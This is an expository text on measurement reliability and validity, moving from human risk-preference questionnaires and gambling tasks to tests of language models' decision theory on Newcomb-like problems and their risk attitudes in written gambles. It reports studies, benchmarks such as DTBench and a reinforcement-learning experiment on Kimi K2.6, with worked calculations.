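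If scores on a typical gambling task correlate at 0.46 with scores on the same task six months later and at 0.08 with scores on a different task, then roughly 8% of the variance reflects something the tasks share, 38% reflects something stable but specific to that task, and 54% reflects error or change. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a researcher would need about 46 such tasks for their average score to have a reliability of 0.80, but only 16 questionnaires that correlate with each other at 0.20.

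### The same people in six gambling tasks

Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, used the same participants to study six of the behavioural tasks in more detail. They classed each person as risk-averse or risk-seeking relative to a risk-neutral chooser, who always takes the option with the highest average payoff. In the card task, 79% of people were risk-seeking, compared with none in the balloon task and between 16% and 32% in the other four. A researcher who had used only the card task would have concluded that most young adults seek risk.

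Only 13% of participants fell into the same class in all six tasks. This figure overstates their consistency, because risk aversion was so common in five of the tasks that many of these matches could be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the results at random within each task, 9% still fell into the same class in all six.

People's rank order changed between tasks too. Rank correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, and the highest was between two tasks that both used lists of lotteries.

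To test whether people have stable attitudes that show up differently in each task, Pedroni and colleagues fitted cumulative prospect theory to choices in three of the tasks. In this model, people can distort probabilities and weigh losses differently from gains. A loss-aversion value above 1 means that a person gives a loss more weight than an equal gain. The median value was 1.36 in one lottery task, 1.64 in another and 0.43 in the card task, so the typical participant gave losses more weight than equal gains in the two lottery tasks and less weight in the card task. Individuals' parameter estimates hardly correlated between tasks, with correlations of 0.12 or less.

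Differences in numeracy did not explain the inconsistency, and most of it remained after correction for measurement error. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people partly construct their preferences while responding to a task, using different strategies for different tasks. They do not rule out a general risk preference, because the correlations between people's choices in different tasks were all positive, though small.

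### Pooling 358 measures

Both papers depend on one sample of young adults. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled individual data from 33 panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly over years. The data covered 358 measures and 579,114 respondents, and yielded 74,264 test-retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years. Only 1,674 of these correlations came from behavioural tasks, which take longer to run and so appear in fewer surveys.

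A test-retest correlation over ten years can be low because the measure is noisy or because people have changed. To separate the two, Bagaïni and colleagues used an existing model of how such correlations decline:

r(t) = rel × (change × (s^t − 1) + 1)

Here t is the interval in years, rel is the reliability, change is the share of the reliable variance due to influences that shift over time, and s is how stable those influences are from year to year. At an interval of zero the correlation equals rel, and after many years it levels off at rel × (1 − change). With invented values of 0.6 for rel, 0.5 for change and 0.8 for s, the correlation would be 0.54 after one year and 0.40 after five, and it would never fall below 0.30.

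The estimated reliability was 0.61 for questionnaires, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for tasks. For frequency measures, it ranged by topic from 0.18 for ethical matters to 0.91 for smoking, while for tasks it ranged only from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment. The tasks had low reliability even though most of them involved several choices and most of the self-reports were a single question.

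Bagaïni and colleagues assessed convergent validity using 65,432 correlations between different measures, from 460,333 people, and found an average of 0.17. The table shows their results beside those from Basel and Berlin. In its last three rows, the first column gives correlations over six months and the second gives the model's estimates of reliability.

| | Basel and Berlin | Pooled panels |
|---|---|---|
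| Questionnaires with each other | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Frequency measures with each other | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Tasks with each other | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Questionnaires with frequency measures | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Questionnaires with tasks | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Frequency measures with tasks | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |
| Stability of questionnaires | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Stability of frequency measures | 0.65 | 0.60 |
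| Stability of tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The levels differ, partly because the two projects used different measures, but in both, the tasks were the least stable measures and were only weakly related to people's self-reports.

### Good experiments that rank people badly

The Stroop task produces a consistent average effect but does not rank people reliably, because they differ so little on it. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox, and it could affect gambling tasks too.

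Suppose 25 people take two gambling tasks. Each person's score on a task is how many percentage points more often they choose the safe option than a risk-neutral person would. The average score and the measurement error are the same in both tasks, which differ only in how much people's true scores vary.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of true scores | 5 | 20 |
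| Standard deviation of error | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of observed scores | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| Standard error of the average | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Task A is better for showing that people avoid risk on average, because its mean is about nine standard errors above zero, compared with four and a half for task B. Task B is better for finding out which people are the most cautious. If true caution correlates at 0.6 with how much insurance people buy, and the insurance figures contain no error, the expected correlation is 0.27 with task A and 0.54 with task B. Raising task A's reliability to 0.80 would take sixteen times as many trials.

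Hedge and colleagues found this pattern in well-known tests of attention and self-control, which students took twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points, and they slow down when the arrows around it point the other way. The size of this slowing had a reliability of 0.40 in one group and 0.57 in another, with 720 trials per session. The five scales of an impulsivity questionnaire given to the same students had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.89. The flanker score is less reliable partly because it is a difference between two reaction times. The subtraction removes each person's general speed, which accounts for much of the stable variation between people.

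Better design can reduce the problem. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes five experiments in which modified versions of these tasks gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials.

It's unclear how much the paradox explains the gambling results. In Frey and colleagues' battery, scores varied about as much on the tasks as on the questionnaires, relative to the average score on each measure, so participants were not all behaving alike. But that variation includes error. If the tasks have similar variation but a lower test-retest correlation, they must have both more error and smaller stable differences between people.

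### Why questionnaires and tasks disagree

Measurement error accounts for some of the disagreement. The correlation of 0.06 in the Basel and Berlin data rises to only 0.11 when corrected for attenuation using the average reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.46. The same kind of correction raises a correlation of 0.1 in the pooled data to 0.26. Both calculations are rough because they use averages over many measures. However, Frey and colleagues also corrected each pair of measures separately and still found a clear gap.

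Noise may matter more for the disagreement among the tasks. In the pooled data, their average correlation of 0.20 is not far below their reliability of 0.25, which would imply a true correlation of about 0.8. The same calculation for Basel and Berlin gives 0.17. One possible reason is that the panel surveys used a narrower set of financial tasks, while the laboratory battery deliberately mixed balloons, cards and lotteries. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, and they doubt that noise is the main cause. However, they analysed why some pairs of measures agree better than others, not how well all the measures would agree without error.

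The measures also seem to capture different things, which fits the finding that similar lottery tasks agree better than dissimilar ones. People have to learn the odds in the balloon task but are told them in a lottery. Numeracy weakly predicted riskier choices in the lotteries, so lottery scores may partly reflect skill. The stakes were small: participants could win or lose at most 15 Swiss francs on a day that paid 120, or 10 euros on a day that paid 80. Questionnaires cover health, sport and social life as well as money. Frequency measures depend on opportunity, since people without a car can't drive recklessly.

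Alternatively, the questionnaires may agree because they share a method. People who think of themselves as adventurous may say so on every form, and the same self-image may bias their reports of past behaviour. Campbell and Fiske warned about this problem, which they called method variance, and R does not rule it out because both kinds of measure behind it are self-reports. The fixed order of the tests put the questionnaires next to one another, which may have added to their agreement, though the tasks were also grouped together and agreed poorly.

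Frey and colleagues answer with evidence from the related field of impulsivity. In a meta-analysis they cite, self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports from people who knew the participant, while behavioural tasks correlated with those reports at about 0.1. Self-reported impulsivity and self-control also predicted outcomes such as drug use and financial security better than tasks did. This suggests that the questionnaires measure more than self-image, though acquaintances' reports may partly reflect how participants described themselves. The evidence for risk preference itself is thinner. Bagaïni and colleagues say few studies have tested whether the measures predict real outcomes, and recommend using records such as hospital visits, investment portfolios and arrests.

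Questionnaires plausibly do well because people can draw on memories of many decisions in many settings when they say how willing they are to take risks. Their answer is then a rough average over situations, which is what Epstein recommended. By contrast, a gambling task records their behavior in one unusual situation for a few minutes.

### Consequences for tests of models

Established questionnaires and tasks for measuring risk preference in people correlate at about 0.1 or less, so a mismatch between choices and self-description isn't unique to AI models. Researchers who find a similar gap in models therefore need a human comparison, or at least the reliability of both measures, before they treat it as a defect specific to models.

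In people, behavioural measures of risk preference were less reliable than questionnaires and barely agreed with one another, so researchers cannot simply treat choices in gambling tasks as the real preference. A gambling task given to a model needs as much evidence of reliability and validity as a questionnaire does.

However, the human results don't show that a model's self-descriptions deserve the same trust. A person can recall years of decisions, but a model in a fresh conversation normally has no memory of its choices in earlier ones. Training may have given it accurate information about its own tendencies, or may only have taught it to describe itself as careful. Researchers have to test which it is, and a model, unlike a person, can easily take 46 gambling tasks many times each.

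## Newcomb's problem and its variants as a test of a model's decision theory

Researchers have tried to find out which theory of rational choice, if any, a model's decisions follow. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by what they are evidence for. The two agree about most everyday decisions, because an act is usually evidence of a good outcome only when it helps to cause that outcome. To tell the two theories apart, researchers use Newcomb-like problems, in which an act is evidence about something it cannot influence.

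### Three problems and three theories

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, a person faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The person can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if they predicted one-boxing.

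A follower of CDT takes both boxes because the contents are already fixed, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one. A follower of EDT takes one box because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third theory, FDT, which treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. It recommends the output that would lead to the best outcome, given that everything computing the function would produce the same output. An accurate predictor has to work out what the person's function will produce, so if the function's output is to take one box, the predictor will have put the million there. FDT therefore also recommends taking one box.

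In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a person and a psychological twin choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. CDT recommends defection because it pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. EDT and FDT recommend cooperation because the twin will almost certainly make the same choice. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem with the twin in the predictor's place.

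In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% risk. CDT recommends smoking to someone who would enjoy it, because abstaining cannot remove a lesion. EDT in its simplest form recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion, unlike a predictor's choice, does not depend on a model of the person's decision.

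| | CDT | EDT (simplest form) | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke |

No single row distinguishes all three theories, so a researcher needs answers to at least two different problems. Some philosophers defend a version of EDT under which an agent would smoke. According to their "tickle defence", people who have already noticed their craving learn nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent following this version would also two-box in Newcomb's problem, as a CDT agent would.

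### Details that change the recommended answer

The recommendations also depend on what the chooser believes about the situation. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists conditions for a valid Newcomb problem. One is that, given their choice, nothing else the participants know should affect how likely they think the prediction is to be right. Neal discusses a game show that fails this condition. The predictor has asked the contestant only whether she is a philosophy student, and she is. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and even EDT then recommends taking both. A model that knows how similar models usually answer could be in much the same position.

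Neal also argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. Participants then could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. If they were the simulation, choosing one box would cause the predictor to fill it, so CDT would recommend one-boxing too. No such predictor exists for people, but anyone with access to a model can run the model on the same prompt in advance. A model that one-boxed for this reason would be following CDT, but a test that counts one-boxing as evidence of EDT would misclassify it.

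The twin prisoner's dilemma has a similar complication, which *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, works out. In its version, both players get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Suppose a model knows that it and its copy cooperate with the same probability, but considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect the copy to cooperate with a probability of 2/3. If it defects, that falls to 1/3. The expected scores are

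cooperate: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3

defect: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

EDT therefore recommends defecting against an exact copy. EDT would recommend cooperating if the model believed that the shared probability was either 0 or 1, because the two choices would always match. Copies that sample their answers at a temperature above 0 can choose differently, so a prompt that only mentions "another instance of this model" doesn't determine what EDT recommends.

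### Skill and attitude in DTBench

DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a team at the AI safety group Redwood Research created it, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Random guessing would get 40% of them right. A second expert checked every answer, and the benchmark's creators believe a perfect reasoner would score at or close to 100%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 98%.

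The other 130 questions measure attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing. Experts still disagree about such questions, so Epoch leaves them out of its accuracy figures. The benchmark instead classifies each answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

If a test combined capability and attitude questions into one score, a model could score badly either because it misunderstood the problems or because it preferred causal decision theory (CDT). A model that could not follow the set-ups would also answer the attitude questions roughly at random, which might be mistaken for a mixed preference between the theories. Scoring capability separately lets a researcher check that a model understands a problem before interpreting its preference.

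Scoring capability and attitude separately does not make them independent, however. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tend to favour EDT, and Anthropic found the same when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. In the benchmark's published results, the correlation between capability and EDT attitudes was about 0.8 across all the models compared and 0.97 among Anthropic's. This is poor evidence of discriminant validity, because a measure of preference should not correlate so strongly with a measure of skill without a reason.

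More capable models may favour EDT because they reason better, or weaker models may share the preference but express it less reliably. Researchers checked the second explanation by comparing models that did equally well on capability questions about the same scenario. Overall capability still predicted the models' attitudes, so misunderstanding of the scenario cannot be the whole explanation. But newer models also differ in their training text and methods, and a correlation across models cannot separate these influences from capability.

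### Seven models and a smaller prize

An informal test in early 2026 covered four American models (Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2) and three Chinese ones (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max). The tester asked each model for its "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem and to an unrelated probability puzzle, and how confident it was in each. All seven models one-boxed on Newcomb's problem.

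The tester then asked whether the answer would change if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. Gemini still one-boxed, but with much less confidence. Finally, the tester asked about the smoking lesion. Qwen declined to give a personal answer, and the other six said they would smoke, though Kimi had little confidence.

FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking, but the evidence that the models follow FDT is weak. The tester used only a few prompts and did not run them repeatedly, so the results cannot distinguish a model that always one-boxes from one that does so half the time. Even if all seven models one-boxed at the same rate, seven matching answers would be compatible with a rate as low as about 65%. The later questions came in the same conversation as the first, so a model's answers were not independent. The tester was also logged in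 to a personal account when testing two of the models, although anonymous runs gave much the same results. The tester acknowledged most of these limits and noted that small changes in wording altered the models' stated confidence.

The change of prize is still a useful idea, because EDT makes an exact prediction about it. Let A be the small prize, B the large prize and p the predictor's accuracy. The expected payoffs according to EDT are

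one box: p × B

two boxes: A + (1 − p) × B

One-boxing is better if p × B is larger than A + (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

p > 1/2 + A/(2B)

With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip. If the large prize is reduced to $1,001, that threshold rises to 0.9995. At an accuracy of 0.99, one-boxing is then worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so an agent that consistently follows EDT has to switch to two-boxing. FDT recommends the same switch if the agent compares the two scenarios that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which the box is 99% likely to be full after one-boxing and 99% likely to be empty after two-boxing.

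The tester drew the opposite conclusion, that a model which switches was not reasoning from principle and had only been adding up expected values that happened to favour one box. Claude's answer included a similar remark. But maximizing expected value, given what each act is evidence for, is the principle of evidential decision theory (EDT). DeepSeek's answer set out this calculation for a 99% accurate predictor and followed the result. Grok's answer reached almost the same two figures but chose one box even though they favoured taking both. Grok looks steadier than DeepSeek, but its choice breaks with EDT.

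The tester's interpretation would be right for a model that claimed to follow a simpler rule, such as always taking one box from a reliable predictor. It would also be hard to apply here, because the prompts did not state the predictor's accuracy. Claude's answer compared winning $1,001 with $1,000, which assumes a perfect predictor, and EDT recommends one box under that assumption. Claude and DeepSeek could therefore have applied the same theory to different assumptions.

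Switching is not proof of EDT either. A chooser who mostly believes CDT but is unsure may one-box with the usual prizes, because one-boxing gives up only $1,000 if CDT is right and gains almost $1 million if EDT is. If the chooser gives EDT a probability c of being right and weights the two theories' verdicts accordingly, one-boxing is better when

B > A / (c × (2p − 1))

The table shows the large prize above which each chooser should take one box, when the small prize is $1,000.

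| Predictor's accuracy | Certain that EDT is right | 10% confident in EDT, 90% in CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.90 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 0.99 | $1,020 | $10,204 |
| 0.9999 | $1,000.20 | $10,002 |

Both choosers one-box when the prize is $1 million, and both two-box when it is $1,001, unless the predictor is almost perfect. They would choose differently with a prize of $5,000 and an accuracy of 0.99. A researcher could state the accuracy, vary it and the prize, and see where a model switches and whether it switches at the same point when the wording changes. This would test for an if-then profile, the kind of stable variation that Mischel and Shoda found in children.

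Varying the predictor's accuracy could also reveal real inconsistency. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one. At 60% accuracy with the usual prizes, the expected value under EDT is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two, while CDT favors two boxes at any accuracy. A chooser who takes one box at 99% and two at 60% is therefore following neither theory.

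### Prisoner's dilemmas with graded similarity

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, ran a graded test of this kind with the prisoner's dilemma. They told each of nine models how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. General kindness is therefore unlikely to explain any cooperation that appeared when the prompt did mention similarity.

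Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at 80% similarity, less often as similarity rose further, and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose close to randomly throughout. With ten answers per level, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is far too small to explain Haiku's fall to zero.

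The models' written reasoning fits their choices. All of the models commonly justified their choices as maximizing their own payoff, and at higher similarity they argued more often that similar reasoners would make the same choice. They rarely showed concern for the players' total payoff. Their choices also changed predictably when the researchers altered the payoffs.

Other results make the test harder to interpret. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In a later experiment, Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that the researchers had based on random noise.

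"80% similar" is also ambiguous. The models most often took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. In a few cases, they assumed that it would otherwise make the opposite choice. With the earlier payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −1, EDT recommends cooperation above a similarity of 50% on the first assumption and above 75% on the second. Two models that start cooperating at different similarity levels may therefore follow the same theory but interpret the score differently.

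### Training Kimi K2.6 to defect

All these studies measured models without changing them. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward, to change the behaviour of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It then checked whether the model's stated decision theory had changed as well.

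Each of the 32 prompts described a one-off game between Kimi and another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. In one game, two market stallholders chose whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, both instances wrote a haiku, and the payoffs depended on whether each haiku mentioned a river. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "twin" or "Newcomb".

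At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the others in its group, then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose the group is large, 90% of its answers cooperate and the payoffs are those used above. A cooperating answer earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, a defecting answer earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the average is 0.9. Training then favours defection, even though the model would earn less if all its answers defected. Bell and colleagues had shown in 2021 that common forms of RL can only settle on CDT-like behaviour in settings like this. It was less clear whether a model trained this way would also endorse CDT when asked about it.

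In sample answers to the market-stall prompt, Kimi held its price at steps 1 and 35 of training, reasoning that an identical copy would do the same. At step 70, the last step, it slashed the price because slashing pays more whatever the other stall does.

The researchers then asked Kimi which decision theory was correct, and compared 1,000 answers with those from before training. Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often after training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The net change of 22 answers was about 32% of those that had originally agreed only with EDT.

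The benchmark result comes from a single answer to each question, so some answers could have changed by chance. If training had no effect, though, answers should have changed in each direction about equally often, and a split of 24 to 2 would be very unlikely. The result is good evidence of an overall shift but doesn't show which individual changes were due to training.

Scoring a single answer to each question can hide a change in how often a model gives each answer. One question mentions a 2013 survey of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in decision theory, in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. It then asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. In about 1,000 answers from each version of the model, the share for CDT rose from 11.8% before training to 25.4% after. The trained model still favoured EDT, and the one answer that counted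 towards its benchmark result was "EDT", so the benchmark recorded no change.

Most of the shift was in questions that resembled the training. Of the 24 answers that moved towards CDT, 21 were to questions about concrete situations with copies, predictors or several parties, and three were to abstract questions. The two answers that moved the other way were also to abstract questions. The evidence that Kimi also changed its view in the abstract therefore comes mainly from the 1,000 answers to the open question.

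Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 runs. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered "yes" in 0 of 20 runs both before and after training. Many LessWrong users favour cooperation, so its two answers after training are hard to reconcile. On the second question, the models' written reasoning tended to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational. The measured effect of training therefore depended on the question, with an almost complete reversal on the first and no change on the second.

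The researchers rewarded only Kimi's choices, but its statements about decision theory moved in the same direction. This shows a causal link between the two in Kimi, which correlations between models could not establish. The link could still be shallow. Kimi may have learned that defection is the right answer in such games and then named CDT because texts about decision theory associate it with defection. Training on prompts that reward cooperation would show whether the link works in both directions.

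After training, the model still answered just under 90% of DTBench's capability questions correctly, and any decline was hard to distinguish from sampling noise. So a model's attitude can change without much change in its skill, even though the two have a correlation of 0.8 across models.

The results also show that consistent scores across runs don't guarantee that a model will answer the same way after further training. Training Kimi for 70 steps on 32 prompts was enough to change its answers, however consistent they had been before. Companies are unlikely to train models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly, and the researchers say they have no good estimate of the size of the effect in ordinary training.

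### Threats to construct validity

A model may recall the answer to a famous problem without applying any theory to it. The prompt in the seven-model test named Newcomb's problem without describing it, so the models had to recall even the set-up from their training text. Removing the familiar names may not be enough, since Kimi reliably recognized the type of problem even though its prompts avoided them. In the market-stall transcript from step 1, Kimi wrote in its reasoning that puzzles like this are usually designed to elicit cooperation between copies.

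What models say about decision theory could also be shaped by recall of their training text and by guesses about what the questioner wants to hear. A commenter on the Kimi experiment suggested that a model may favour FDT because people who bring up such a niche theory usually support it. Recall is a less likely explanation for the results of Kundu and colleagues, since a model would have to work out the right choice for each similarity level and set of payoffs. For the same reason, varying the prizes and the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem is a better test than asking for a verdict on the original version.

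DTBench's answer labels cause a separate problem. The benchmark sorts attitudes by EDT and CDT, but when the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite theory, both named FDT in all 100 runs. Before training, Kimi also mostly favoured FDT and related theories. FDT and EDT give the same answer to most of the benchmark's questions, so a high "EDT" score mainly shows that a model rejects CDT.

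Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's answers, examined the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. She first set aside 16 "confounded" questions, whose answers depend on more than the model's preferred decision theory. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will behave more in line with CDT than EDT. Opus answered "no" all four times, which the benchmark counts as the CDT answer. But a model could answer "no" simply because it thinks an assistant has no such duty.

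Of the remaining 17 questions, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer in 13, so a preference for FDT cannot explain why Opus departed from EDT in those cases. One of the 13 resembles a smoking lesion problem. EDT (with the tickle defence) and FDT both recommend smoking in that problem, but Opus chose the equivalent of abstaining. Apart from one question that mentions EDT by name, the theories clearly differ in only two of the 17.

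Questions based on Parfit's hitchhiker would better separate functional decision theory (FDT) from causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT). A driver will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the person will pay after reaching town. Once in town, a follower of CDT or EDT has no reason to pay, because payment can neither cause the rescue nor provide further evidence of it. A follower of FDT pays, because the driver's prediction depended on the same decision procedure that the person uses in town.

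A reliability coefficient depends on true variance between models. When all seven models one-box, that variance is zero and the coefficient is undefined, however consistently each model answers. This is an extreme form of the reliability paradox. Because the models all give the same answer, the question cannot show which one leans furthest towards EDT.

People disagree far more than the models do. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured one box and 39% favoured both. Among 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% both. The models' agreement therefore does not simply reflect a consensus among experts, and it could come from similar training text, training methods or reasoning. Graded problems reveal differences between models that the famous version does not. Kundu and colleagues' nine models ranged from constant defection to full cooperation at high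 similarity. That is enough variation to calculate a reliability coefficient if the researchers repeat the test, although nine models would give only a rough estimate.

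## Risk attitudes of models in written gambles

Written gambles allow finer measurement than Newcomb's problem, to which seven models all gave the same answer. With a gamble, a researcher can change the sums in small steps until the model switches from one option to the other. Researchers can also easily repeat and reword gambles to test whether a model's choices stay the same despite changes that should not matter.

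### The sure amount a model values the same as a gamble

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured risk attitudes with certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser values the same as a given gamble. In their basic task, the gamble pays 20 points or nothing with equal probability, so it is worth 10 points on average. The alternative is a sure amount between 5 and 15 points. The researchers offered each of the eleven whole amounts 50 times, counted how often the model took it, and fitted a curve to the results:

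P(sure amount) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × x)))

Here x is the sure amount, and the certainty equivalent is the x at which the curve crosses 50%, which is −a/b. With invented values of −18 for a and 2 for b, the certainty equivalent is 9 points. This model would take a sure 8 points in 12% of runs, 9 points in 50% and 10 points in 88%. The gamble's expected value is 10 points, so the model's risk premium is 1 point, or 10% of the expected value.

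Leading models rarely switch so gradually from the gamble to the sure amount. Many always choose the gamble over a sure 9 points but always choose a sure 10 points over the gamble. Any certainty equivalent between 9 and 10 fits that pattern, and the method gives 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat a score of about 9.5 as risk neutrality. The test cannot distinguish a risk-neutral model from a slightly cautious one that would accept as little as 9.1 points.

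### Repeated runs and irrelevant details

The researchers examined two kinds of reliability. Sampling stability is test-retest reliability across repeated runs of one prompt, and perturbation stability is parallel-forms reliability across versions of the prompt that differ in irrelevant details. To measure sampling stability, they simulated 2,000 new sets of answers from the observed frequencies to see how much the certainty equivalent would vary. To measure perturbation stability, they changed one detail at a time and recorded the largest gap between the resulting certainty equivalents.

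The details included the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or in separate conversations. The researchers also tried 37 versions of the wording, some in the style of a drill sergeant or a legal contract, and 31 versions to test the effect of an added sentence such as "It is a Tuesday." The table gives the results, in points, for four leading models of 2026.

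| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are spreads, so a higher number means less stability. Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although the paper's discussion of the figures calls it the most stable. The rows for wording and added sentences leave out the most extreme fifth of the versions, so the full range is wider.

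Averaging over 50 runs reduces the sampling error in Opus's certainty equivalent to about 0.04 points, but showing the sure amounts separately instead of together changes the certainty equivalent by 1.46 points. A researcher who repeated only one format would report a margin of error far too narrow.

However, some of the added sentences may be relevant to the choice, such as those stating that the points matter a great deal or that they convert to computing credits. A chooser with a settled attitude to risk could reasonably respond to either, so not all of Opus's 0.907 counts as unreliability. Option order is clearly irrelevant, yet it moved Opus by 0.95. The zeros for the other models also need some caution. If a model switches abruptly between 9 and 10, its underlying preference could move from 9.1 to 9.9 without affecting the score.

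### Why newer models are more stable

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models, from the GPT-4 generation to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes per generation. Both kinds of spread generally shrank from one generation to the next, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. The models also moved towards risk neutrality. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The shift was less steady in small models, and the certainty equivalent for the smallest fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a point of neutrality.

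The researchers suspect that both trends have the same cause. A model that calculates the gamble's expected value and picks the larger amount will make the same choice however the question is worded. Its score would then be reliable even if the model had no deeper attitude to risk. In support of this, early models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

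However, lack of skill doesn't explain all of the older models' caution. The researchers compared older and newer models from seven families on more realistic decisions, and examined 13,538 answers in which a model rejected the option with the higher expected value. Most of the models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers and rarely got it wrong. The older models more often let details of the scenario override the calculation. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These results suggest that the newer models differ from the older ones in the rule they apply as well as in their arithmetic, although written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its choice.

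Other rules can produce stable choices too. In some scenarios, a bad outcome in the prompt would cause a disaster, such as the closure of a bridge. Models were cautious in these scenarios, and rewording moved their certainty equivalents by 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the bad outcome was a lower number with no stated consequence, rewording moved the certainty equivalents of cautious models by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively conclude that choices are stable when the prompt makes clear which rule applies.

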